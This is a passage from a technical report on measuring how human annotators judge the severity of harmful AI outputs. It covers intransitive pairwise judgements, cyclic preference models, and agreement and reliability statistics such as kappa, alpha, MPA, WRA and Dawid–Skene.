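The two circles are B, C, D and A, B, D. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of circles to the largest possible number, which is (n³ − n)/24 when the number of outputs, n, is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when it is even. For five outputs the maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

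A coefficient of 0.6 from five outputs is weak evidence that judgements are transitive. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, points out that comparing three items in pairs allows eight patterns of answers, of which six are orders and two are circular. Random answers therefore make a quarter of triads circular on average, or 2.5 of the 10 triads among five outputs. They produce two or fewer circular triads, and so a coefficient of at least 0.6, 47% of the time, and none at all 12% of the time. Seven outputs give a much better test, because random answers then produce 8.75 circular triads on average, and three or fewer only 3% of the time.

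The number of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far an annotator is from a consistent order. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of 102 items in perfect order except for one reversed pair. If the reversed items are two places apart, there is one circular triad. If they are the first and the last, there are 100. A careful annotator who misclicks once, when comparing the mildest output with the worst, can therefore appear very inconsistent. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) raises a related objection to an "index of intransitivity" devised by other researchers, that the index is not based on a model of choice.

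### Why judgements form cycles

One person can make circular judgements by attending to different attributes in different pairs. In the classic experiment, *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles. Five of the gambles formed a series, each with a slightly bigger prize and a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before. People tended to take the bigger prize when comparing neighbours in the series, because the chances looked alike, but the safer gamble when comparing the two ends, where the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky showed each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make the repetition less obvious.

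The same thing could happen with a series of five answers, each recommending a slightly higher dose than the last but admitting its uncertainty slightly more openly. An annotator who can't see the difference in dose between neighbouring answers will call the earlier one worse each time, because it is less honest. When comparing the first answer with the fifth, the same annotator notices the difference in dose and calls the fifth worse.

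A cycle can also arise among annotators whose individual rankings are all transitive. Suppose three annotators judge E and two new answers, F and G. E is curt and labels its dose a guess. F politely gives twice the safe dose and invents a doctor. G gives the correct dose, leaves out the warning about food, and insults the user.

| Annotator's main concern | Worst | Middle | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
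| Physical harm | E | F | G |
| Deception | F | G | E |
| Offence | G | E | F |

Two of the three raters call E worse than F, two call F worse than G, and two call G worse than E. The majority judgements form a cycle even though each rater's own judgements are transitive. Cycles can also arise when separate measurements take the place of raters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) counted measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which language model was better, and found that majority cycles were widespread once accuracy and efficiency were combined. A team that grades harm, deception and offence separately and then takes a majority vote of the three grades could also get cycles.

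Chance is the third cause. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and an annotator ranks B above C with probability 0.8, C above D with probability 0.7, and B above D with probability 0.9. If the annotator judges each pair once, the judgements will still form a circle with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.11, so an observed rate of 11% would not be evidence against the model.

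The layout of the task can also produce circular judgements. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left will produce a cycle if the pairs appear as C–B, D–C and B–D. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that language models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have intransitive preferences, so it makes sense to randomise the order within each pair for both people and models.

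### The mixture argument

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken changing preferences for intransitive ones. In their example, a student repeatedly offers an academic a choice between two of three meeting places. Each pair comes up 30 times. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so each day's choices follow a transitive order.

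An annotator could likewise care most about injury in one session and about lying in the next. Three statements can test whether a mixture of transitive rankings could explain a set of judgements: "C is worse than B", "D is worse than C" and "B is worse than D". Any ranking of the three answers makes one or two of these statements true. In any mixture of rankings, the shares of judgements in favour of each statement must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Regenwetter and colleagues write the same condition as a set of triangle inequalities.

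| C worse than B | D worse than C | B worse than D | Sum | Weak transitivity | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | fails | possible |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.1 | fails | impossible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.1 | holds | impossible |

Neither test implies the other, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also notes. For up to five outputs, checking this condition for every triad is enough.

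These are true probabilities, and observed shares are noisy estimates of them. With ten comparisons per pair, a sum of 2.1 has a standard error of 0.25, so the 7-in-10 cycle is compatible with a mixture. Even with about 170 comparisons per pair, a test would show that a true sum of 2.1 exceeds 2 only about half the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the condition to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, many of them designed to provoke cycles. They found about as many violations as a 5% error rate would produce. *Risky decision making* adds that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reanalysed six replications with a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fitted most individuals well, and many of them predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity.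 Both findings can be true because a mixture of transitive orders can violate weak stochastic transitivity.

Passing the mixture test does not prove transitivity either. Three shares drawn at random between 0 and 1 would pass it two times in three. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that the test uses only the share for each pair and ignores the pattern of each person's answers. If half the annotators choose B over C, C over D and D over B, and the other half make the opposite choices, every share is 50% and the data pass the test, although every annotator is intransitive. A team can detect this only if the same person judges all three pairs.

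### Separating scores from cycles

A Hodge decomposition splits each pair's log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. With three outputs and equal numbers of comparisons, each pair's cyclic part is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the circle. In Xing's example, where C wrongly came out above D, that sum is 2.0.

| Judgement | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
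|---|---|---|---|
| C worse than B | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| D worse than C | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B worse than D | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The score part adds up to zero around the circle, as differences between scores must. It puts B at 0, D at 1.07 and C at 1.33. Summing the squares of the numbers in each column shows how large the cyclic part is. The sum is 1.33 for the cyclic column and 4.32 for the log-odds, so 31% of the pattern is cyclic. In the 7-in-10 cycle, the cyclic share would be 100%. With more outputs, a computer uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, and the remainder is cyclic.

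Noise can also make votes partly cyclic, so the measured cyclic share should be compared with the share that noise alone would produce. Xing made this comparison for votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After ties and rarely compared pairs were dropped, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained, with a cyclic share of 4.2%. Xing then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score, and simulated new votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty, so a single score per model doesn't fully explain the real votes.

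The misfit is tiny in practice, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. No single set of three models stood out, and the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half-wins. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which could create a cyclic part even if each voter's judgements were transitive.

These votes are about which answer people prefer. No published study seems to have measured how often people's judgements of harm or deception in AI outputs form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested whether LLM judges are transitive when they compare long answers to general questions, but this can't show how people judge harm. Each team therefore has to measure its own rate of cycles, which could be higher for harm than for general quality because annotators have several attributes to weigh, or lower because the differences between outputs are often larger.

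### Models that allow cycles

Okahara and colleagues add a cyclic term for each pair to the Bradley–Terry model, with a prior that pulls these terms towards zero unless the data strongly support them. In simulations with ten items and 20 comparisons per pair, the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true log-odds only 36% of the time, compared with 93% for the model with cyclic terms, whose intervals were more than twice as wide. The simulated data had a large cyclic part, so the difference in coverage would be smaller for data like the Arena votes. For ten outputs, the model has nine free scores and 36 free cyclic terms. For 100 outputs, it has 4,851 free cyclic terms.

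The model can also include known facts about each pair to help explain cycles. In a flock of ten canaries that fought 10,693 times, males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. About 43% of the pattern was cyclic, and these two facts accounted for 34% of the cyclic part. In a severity study, the model might similarly include whether both answers give the same dose.

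When no complete order exists, Okahara and colleagues recommend sorting the items into blocks and ranking one block above another only if the evidence supports every comparison between their items. Under a strict limit on errors, all ten canaries ended up in one block. In a severity report, the same method could be used to rank E as worse than B, C and D without imposing an order on those three.

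General preference models do something similar for new text. They replace an answer's score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, this list describes an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and the log-odds that one answer is worse than another are the sine of the angle between their arrows. With B at 0°, C at 120° and D at 240°, each step round the circle gives log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70. This reproduces the 7-in-10 cycle that the Bradley–Terry model could not represent.

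The simplest version has no room for E, however. E's arrow would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of all three others, which is impossible when they are spread evenly round the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists make room for such an answer in some cases, but that for any fixed length some cycle leaves no room. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

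log-odds = (score of first − score of second) + cyclic term.

If E scores 3 and the others 0, the cyclic term, which is at most 1 here, can't stop E from being judged worst.

Huang and colleagues compared the models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of several answers. The table gives the percentage correct, using the hybrid version with the highest average.

| Starting model | Measure | Bradley–Terry | General preference, best version | Hybrid |
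|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Average | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Gemma-2B | Safety | 80.67 | 81.11 | 82.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 92.67 | 92.22 | 92.89 |

The hybrid's average is 1.23 points above the best alternative for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger. On safety, the larger model gains only 0.22. Removing one design feature from another version of the larger hybrid raised its average by 0.58, so differences of this size may not mean much. The benchmark also has correct answers, so a higher score on it doesn't show that people's judgements are intransitive.

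Without a single severity score for each answer, a developer can't block every answer above a certain severity or calculate average severity over many prompts. One substitute is an answer's average probability of being judged worse than the other answers in a fixed set, but this depends on which answers are in the set. In the 7-in-10 cycle, B, C and D tie. Adding a near-copy of B to the set raises C to 0.57 and lowers D to 0.43, although neither answer has changed. The hybrid model keeps a score that a developer could use, with the cyclic term as a warning, but Huang and colleagues found signs that the cyclic term had captured some of the ordering that belonged in the score.

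Another option is to fit several scales. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models, whose choices can look circular when they reflect several competing preferences. Each ordering is transitive, so scores within an ordering remain meaningful. This is often the most useful approach for severity, because a team can frequently guess what the orderings are and ask raters about them directly.

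### A procedure for testing transitivity

The test should include triads in which a cycle is plausible. A triad in which everyone calls the same output the worst can't form a cycle, so it can't test transitivity. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* warns that the assumptions behind Bradley–Terry scores can fail when items differ in several ways at once or form subgroups of similar items. A good triad therefore contains one output that is dangerous but honest, one that is deceptive but less dangerous, and one that is mainly offensive. The team should also add some randomly chosen triads to estimate how common cycles are overall.

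Five outputs make a convenient set, because they form ten pairs and ten triads. Thirty annotators who each judge all ten pairs give 300 judgements, enough to make a 7-in-10 majority convincing. They should see the pairs in random order, with other material in between, so that they don't rely on memory of their earlier answers. A few of them should repeat the whole set several times, because a person can change their mind often without making circular judgements. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, whose title describes this pattern, used 15 choices for each of ten pairs.

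The team then fits a Bradley–Terry model and simulates the same study from it many times. The simulations give the number of circular triads per annotator and the cyclic share to expect from noise alone. If the observed figures are higher, the team checks each triad's majorities and whether its three shares add up to between 1 and 2. With ten triads, one may look suspicious by chance, so the team should confirm any cycle with new annotators.

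| Circles within annotators | Majority judgements | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than simulated | No cycle | Chance | Keep one scale |
| No more than simulated | Cycle | Annotators with different priorities | Split by attribute |
| More than simulated, same direction on repetition | Either | Attention shifts between attributes | Split by attribute |
| More than simulated, direction varies | Either | Carelessness or changing priorities | Check the annotators before changing the scale |

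To split the scale, the team repeats the test on the same triads but asks about one attribute at a time, such as "Which answer could cause the worse injury?" or "Which leaves the reader with the more misleading impression?" If the cycles disappear, the overall question caused them, and the team should keep the scales separate. If a cycle remains within one attribute, the wording may still cover two things. For example, some annotators may count omissions as misleading while others count only false statements.

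A large enough study will find some cyclic structure in almost any set of judgements, so statistical significance alone is a poor reason to split the scale. A cyclic share slightly above noise, as in the Arena votes, rarely justifies giving up a single score. The team should split the scale when the cycle affects a decision, such as which of two models looks safer or whether an answer exceeds the blocking limit.

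## Checking whether annotators are consistent and comparable

Judgements that form no cycles can still be inconsistent or hard to compare. A team needs to check separately whether annotators repeat their own judgements, agree with one another, and mean the same thing by each grade, because a good result on one check is only weak evidence about the others.

### Repeating a judgement

A team can check whether annotators repeat their own judgements with a retest, showing them some of the same outputs again after a delay. Researchers rarely do this. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Only one was about abusive language. In the papers that revealed the delay, annotators usually saw the repeats in the same session, so they may have remembered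 their first answers.

The researchers then ran their own retest, in which US crowdworkers labelled 50 texts as offensive or not offensive twice, two weeks apart. The 16 who finished gave the same label both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different people agreed in 68.3%. Both figures would probably be higher for ordinary material, because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

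If an annotator gives their usual label with probability p each time, they repeat themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 74% therefore corresponds to giving the usual label about 85% of the time. The formula also works for comparisons. If an annotator's choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they will make the same choice twice 61% of the time when two outputs are one logit apart, and 96% of the time when they are four logits apart. Even a careful annotator won't reach 100% on close pairs, so a team should compare the observed consistency with the model's prediction for the same pairs.

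Fifty repeats are also too few to assess one person, because the 95% interval around a rate near 74% extends about 12 percentage points either way. Over four labelling tasks with 200 repeats in total, the annotators' individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, and chance alone would produce much of that spread.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a better design for comparisons. Annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the answers in the opposite order. They also saw catch items, in which the two answers were identical. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while different annotators' ratings were within one point in 78% to 84% of cases. One point is a lenient margin for severity ratings, though, because a 2 and a 3 may fall on opposite sides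 of the threshold for blocking an answer.

A long delay before a retest makes it harder for annotators to answer from memory, but it also gives them time to change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after their main annotation work to study how their competence develops. A changed grade may be an improvement. The direction of the changes helps distinguish noise from drift. If grades go up about as often as down, annotators are probably just unsure. If most go down, annotators may have become used to bad answers, and the team should show them the rubric's anchors more often.

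### Measuring agreement

Suppose a pharmacist and two laypeople grade the same ten answers.

| Annotator | Grades for the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Layperson 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| Layperson 2 | 0, 0, 3, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3 |

Each layperson gives the same grade as the pharmacist seven times out of ten. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

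κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the share of answers two people would grade the same if each kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. Here it is 0.25 for both pairs, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 for both. But the first layperson is never more than one grade away from the pharmacist, while the second gives a 3 to an answer the pharmacist considers harmless.

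Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted κ = 1 − average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance.

The penalty is usually the squared difference between the grades, so the penalty for confusing 0 with 3 is nine times the penalty for confusing 0 with 1. The average penalty is 0.3 for the first layperson and 1.1 for the second, compared with the 2.54 expected by chance for either.

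Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it calculates the chance penalty by pairing all the grades in the study, whoever gave them. Analysts often prefer it because it works with any number of annotators and with missing grades.

| Pair | Same grade | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist and layperson 1 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Pharmacist and layperson 2 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

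Using squared differences treats the steps between grades as equal. The ordinal version of alpha instead bases the distance between two grades on how many of the grades given in the study fall between them. In this example it gives almost the same values, 0.88 and 0.58.

All these statistics can be misleading when one grade is rare, as the top grades for harm often are. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two annotators who label 100 posts. One labels none of them as hate speech and the other labels one. They agree on 99 posts, but their kappa is 0, because chance agreement is also 99%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a similar gap in real data. Annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam more than 97% of the time, but the average kappa across languages was only 0.25.

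Some researchers therefore use Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels. For two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. In the example with 100 posts, chance agreement falls to 0.01 and AC1 is 0.99. That number isn't very useful either, because the annotators disagreed about the only post that anyone considered hateful. A safety team should also report how often annotators agree about outputs that at least one called unsafe.

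### How well annotators agree about harm

In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, workers tried to make a model say something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The project included an early test of agreement, in which three reviewers each rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators that ignores the order of grades, was 0.32 among the original worker and the reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers merged the grades into successful (3 or 4) and unsuccessful, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

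Merging labels had a similar effect in *RedVox* (2026), in which two native speakers per language judged 250 outputs from speech models in five languages. AC1 was 0.65 with three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe) and 0.78 after the researchers merged the last two. In French it rose from 0.66 to 0.96. The French speakers agreed almost perfectly about which outputs had a problem but often disagreed about how serious the problem was. A severity scale depends on that second judgement, so high agreement on safe/unsafe labels is weak evidence that people can grade severity.

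Agreement can be much higher when annotators apply a detailed policy. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labelled AI responses under a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Their Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.786 and ranged from 0.475 to 1.000 depending on the source of the prompts. Kappa was lower for prompts from an attack method called DAN (0.527) than for those from another method, GCG (0.725), even though the annotators were unanimous on more of the DAN responses (92% versus 80%). This is probably because almost all the DAN responses had the same label, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

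*CASTLE* (2026) had ten experts rate the safety of answers to students and used the average of their ratings as its reference. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.87. If that figure describes the average, a single expert's ratings would have a reliability of only 0.87 / (10 − 9 × 0.87) = 0.40, so a team that uses one expert per answer should expect a reliability well below 0.87.

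Agreement also depends on which model produced the outputs. Ford and colleagues found that annotators readily agreed on how harmful answers from GPT-4o and Qwen Omni were, but differed more over those from GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models. A team that has measured agreement on one model's outputs should therefore measure it again before using the same annotators and rubric on another's.

### Why annotators disagree

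*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists several reasons why careful annotators give different labels. The text may be ambiguous, the annotator may be unsure, annotators may have different views, or several labels may be correct. Carelessness and a vague rubric also lower agreement, so a team can't determine the cause of low agreement from the agreement statistic alone.

Asking annotators to rate the same items again can help, because even people who disagree with each other should each give the same answers twice. Abercrombie and colleagues built a grid from this idea and applied it to the 50 texts in their offensive-language task.

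| | Annotators agree with one another | Annotators disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators repeat their own labels | Straightforward text (38%) | Different views (18%) |
| Annotators change their own labels | Shared errors, or values that changed (14%) | Ambiguous text or poor work (30%) |

The grid is plausible, but its first test did not support it. Two researchers labelled each text as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. They agreed poorly on the offensive-language texts (a kappa of 0.26), and across the four tasks their final labels had no significant relationship with the two kinds of agreement.

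Overall, annotators contradicted themselves on 25.6% of the offensive-language texts and contradicted one another on 31.7%. If each person's two answers are independent, the rate of disagreement between people equals the average rate at which they contradict themselves, plus an amount that depends on how much their views differ. On that assumption, about four fifths of the disagreement between annotators would have occurred even if they had all held the same views. The study was small and used deliberately difficult texts, but it suggests that split votes don't always reflect different values.

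*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of items, the stable tendencies of individual annotators, and the tendency of particular pairs of annotators to agree or disagree. In its case study, disagreement came largely from the last two and was not mainly random. This varies between datasets, so each team has to check whether disagreement among its own annotators is mostly random or systematic.

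If the rubric is at fault, agreement should rise when the team improves it. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes three annotators looking for arguments with unstated parts, whose alpha on the first set of texts was 0.018, barely better than chance. The researchers then required annotators to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, and later narrowed the topics that counted. By the third set, alpha was 0.454. The researchers also found that one annotator had been inconsistent throughout, so a vague rubric and poor work can occur together.

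A rise in agreement doesn't prove that the rubric became clearer. In the project that supplied the example of 100 posts, pairs of annotators discussed their labels between rounds, and their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. They may have understood the task better, or learned to give the answer their partner would give. New annotators who have read only the final rubric would be a fairer test of its clarity.

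Asking annotators for their reasons also helps separate mistakes from real disagreement. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators label whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label, then judge in a second round whether the labels and explanations were valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it. A team grading severity could do the same when annotators' grades differ. An annotator who gave D a 0 because "a doctor approved it" will probably withdraw the grade on learning that there is no such doctor, while someone who thinks the false claim doesn't matter will keep it. The second disagreement is real, and the team has to decide how to combine or report the different views.

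### Whether a grade means the same to everyone

Annotators who differ only in strictness can disagree about almost every grade. Suppose one annotator gives grades of 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and another always grades the same output one point higher. They rank the outputs in the same order, but they never agree exactly, and their weighted kappa is only 0.57.

A new annotator in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) seems to have differed partly in this way, finding stigma in 66.7% of items while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if all three had ranked the items identically, the new annotator would have disagreed with the first colleague on at least 37% of items and with the second on at least 42%.

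A strictness term corrects for this if the effect is the same for all outputs. Mishra and colleagues assume much less. In their model, described earlier, each annotator perceives severity in their own way, and two annotators' perceptions need not fit a common scale. They then examine how well each person's or group's grades respond to severity.

Nobody can observe true severity, so the researchers need a reference that labels each output safe or unsafe. The labels can come from trained annotators who follow written guidelines, or from the rest of the crowd, leaving out the group under study so that it isn't compared with itself. Crowd members grade outputs from 0 to 4, so the researchers convert the grades to safe/unsafe labels at each of the four possible cutoffs and average the results.

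The first of their two metrics, monotonic precision area (MPA), tests whether each higher grade signals more severity. For every grade s, an analyst finds Precision(s), the share of outputs with that grade that the reference calls unsafe. The next step compares this share with the highest share reached at or below each lower grade:

Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max(Precision(0), …, Precision(i))], summed over the grades i below s.

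MPA is the sum of the Y values divided by the largest possible sum, which is 2 for three grades and 6 for five grades. Negative results count as 0.

| Share unsafe at grades 0, 1 and 2 | Y(1) | Y(2) | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.3 | 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.1 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 |

In the second row, the top grade no longer signals more severity than the middle one, and the score drops sharply.

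The second metric, weighted recall area (WRA), is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen safe one, with no credit for ties. Suppose an annotator gives grades 0, 1 and 2 to 10%, 30% and 60% of unsafe outputs, and to 60%, 30% and 10% of safe ones. WRA is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72.

WRA and MPA detect different faults. In a simulation, Mishra and colleagues had some annotators give 0 to all milder outputs and a random grade above 0 to severe ones. WRA and ordinary rank correlations hardly changed, because severe outputs still got higher grades than milder ones. MPA fell substantially, because a grade of 4 no longer indicated a worse output than a grade of 1.

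### What changes with the reference

Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to two public datasets. The first contains AI-generated images with their prompts. A crowd graded these for harm from 0 to 4, and the researchers divided the crowd into 30 groups by gender, ethnicity and age. Five trained annotators also labelled each image safe or unsafe. On average, 4.09 of the five agreed, which is closer to the 3.4 expected from coin tosses than to unanimity.

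| Reference | Groups with the lowest MPA | Their WRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | Latinx and East Asian groups | Similar to other groups |
| Rest of the crowd | Black groups | Also the lowest |

Latinx and East Asian annotators could therefore separate safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other annotators, but their higher grades were a weaker sign that an image broke the guidelines. Black annotators looked unresponsive only when compared against the other groups' judgements. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may overlook harms that historically marginalised groups notice and the guidelines cover. This fits their finding that Black and Latinx annotators matched the guidelines best on images that showed bias, but the study doesn't directly test the explanation.

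The second dataset has 107,620 online comments, which people graded for toxicity from 0 to 4. It has no trained annotators, so each group could only be compared with the rest of the crowd. MPA was lower for groups who considered religion important and for LGBTQ+ groups. Annotators aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because they knew the slang best. The image results changed a lot with the reference, so these rankings could also change if the groups were compared with trained annotators.

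Another weakness of MPA is that it depends on how common unsafe outputs are. The annotator with a WRA of 0.72 gets an MPA of 0.71 if half the outputs are unsafe, but only 0.38 if a tenth are, without grading any differently. MPA is therefore suitable for comparing groups who graded the same outputs, but risky for comparing kinds of harm. Mishra and colleagues make the risky comparison when they conclude that crowds respond less to the severity of bias than to the severity of sexual or violent content.

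They say nobody should use the metrics to exclude groups, but they also recommend choosing the most responsive annotators from every group. If the rest of the crowd is the reference, this would select the Black annotators who agree most with everyone else and lose the views that the diverse sample was meant to capture.

### The dispute over a common scale

Mishra and colleagues object to item response models, such as Rasch models and the graded response model, because these models project everyone's perceptions onto one scale, so legitimate differences appear as misfit or leftover error. Their best evidence is the result for Black annotators. An analyst who fitted a common scale to the crowd's grades alone might have concluded that these annotators were noisy, with no reason to suspect that they agreed better with expert guidelines.

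Rasch practitioners hold that comparing scores requires a common scale. Suppose one group gives model 1 an average grade of 1.8 and another gives model 2 an average of 1.4. Model 1 may be more harmful, or the first group may be stricter. MPA can't distinguish these explanations. If there are three grades and the share of unsafe outputs rises with each, MPA equals the share at the top grade minus the share at the bottom. A group with shares of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and a group with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore both score 0.8, although outputs that the second group grades 1 are unsafe twice as often.

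The new metrics also use a common standard, which is the reference. Their advantage is that the analyst has to choose the reference openly and can try another. The case for a common scale seems stronger when the team is comparing models or setting a blocking limit. But the team should calculate the misfit for each group and repeat the comparison with a second reference before treating any group's grades as error.

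### Anchors, vignettes and group tests

As explained earlier, a team can correct for strictness if annotators grade some of the same outputs. The team needs to include some whose grades it hasn't announced, because an annotator who has read in the rubric that anchor B is a 1 will give B a 1, however strict they are.

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes for this purpose. For example, when they compare how people in different countries rate their own health, they also ask each person to rate short descriptions of imaginary patients. They then record whether each person placed themselves below, level with or above each patient.

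An output can fall in five positions relative to a mild and a severe vignette: below the mild one, level with it, between the two, level with the severe one, or above it. Suppose a strict pharmacist grades the mild vignette 1, the severe vignette 3, and a new answer 2, while a lenient layperson grades them 0, 2, and 1. Their grades differ, but both placed the answer between the vignettes.

The method assumes that each annotator applies the same standards to the vignettes as to the outputs, and that all annotators understand the vignettes the same way. D would be a poor vignette for laypeople who believe the invented doctor. A plain statement such as "the answer recommends twice the safe dose" is harder to misunderstand.

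An analyst can check the second assumption by testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups rate an output differently even after the analyst adjusts for how strict each group is overall. Suppose pharmacists are one logit stricter than laypeople on most outputs. For output D, 95% of pharmacists and 50% of laypeople give a rating of at least 2, a gap of 2.9 logits. Subtracting the general difference leaves 1.9 logits specific to D. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 in each group, it is about 1.1, which is too large to rule out chance.

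These tests are partly circular, because the analyst needs some outputs that work the same way in both groups to estimate general strictness. If the groups differ by one logit on half the outputs and by three on the other half, the analyst can't tell from the data which half reflects the general difference in strictness, so someone has to decide from the content of the outputs.

An annotator's strictness can also vary with the topic. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to label 56 posts, seven about each of eight social groups. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each group, which gave every annotator eight strictness scores. People applied the hate speech label more readily to posts about groups they considered more competent. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point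 scale, went with 3% more hate labels. The effect is small, but a single strictness correction for each person would not remove it.

Testing only for differences between demographic groups may miss most of the differences in how annotators label. *Who and What?* (2026) found that much of the variation in labels may come from how individual annotators respond to certain items, rather than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A team can look for these individual differences by checking which annotators, whatever their background, give unexpected grades to the same outputs.

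### Models of annotator reliability

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and give reliable ones more weight. The standard version, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, assumes that every output has one true label and that each annotator has fixed error rates, such as the probability of calling an unsafe output safe. The algorithm can start from the majority labels and use them to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving accurate annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

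A model that estimates annotators' accuracy from their agreement with each other works well when most people are trying to find the same answer and some are careless, but badly when a minority notices something that others miss. Suppose three people label 100 outputs. Two of them label the same 20 unsafe. The third, who is disabled, flags those and 20 more that demean disabled people. The model estimates that the first two annotators are perfectly accurate and that the third wrongly flags a quarter of safe outputs.

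The two-to-one majority is only part of the reason for this conclusion. The model also assumes that annotators make errors independently, which makes it unlikely that two people would miss exactly the same 20 outputs. In the model, their shared error therefore counts as evidence that they are right.

Simpler rules have the same flaw. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a competition on detecting hate speech. When two annotators disagreed, the organisers sometimes accepted the label from the more reliable one, meaning the one whose earlier labels had more often matched other people's. Someone who often disagreed with the majority would lose these conflicts even when they were right.

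*ARTICLE*, by Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, proposes judging annotators of offensive speech by their self-consistency instead, because a sincere difference of opinion can look like poor work. To estimate how consistent each person's labels are, it uses a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. The disabled annotator in the example could then count as reliable if the extra labels follow a clear pattern. But an annotator who calls everything safe without reading it would also look perfectly consistent, so the team still needs catch items with an obviously dangerous answer.

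## Combining annotators who disagree

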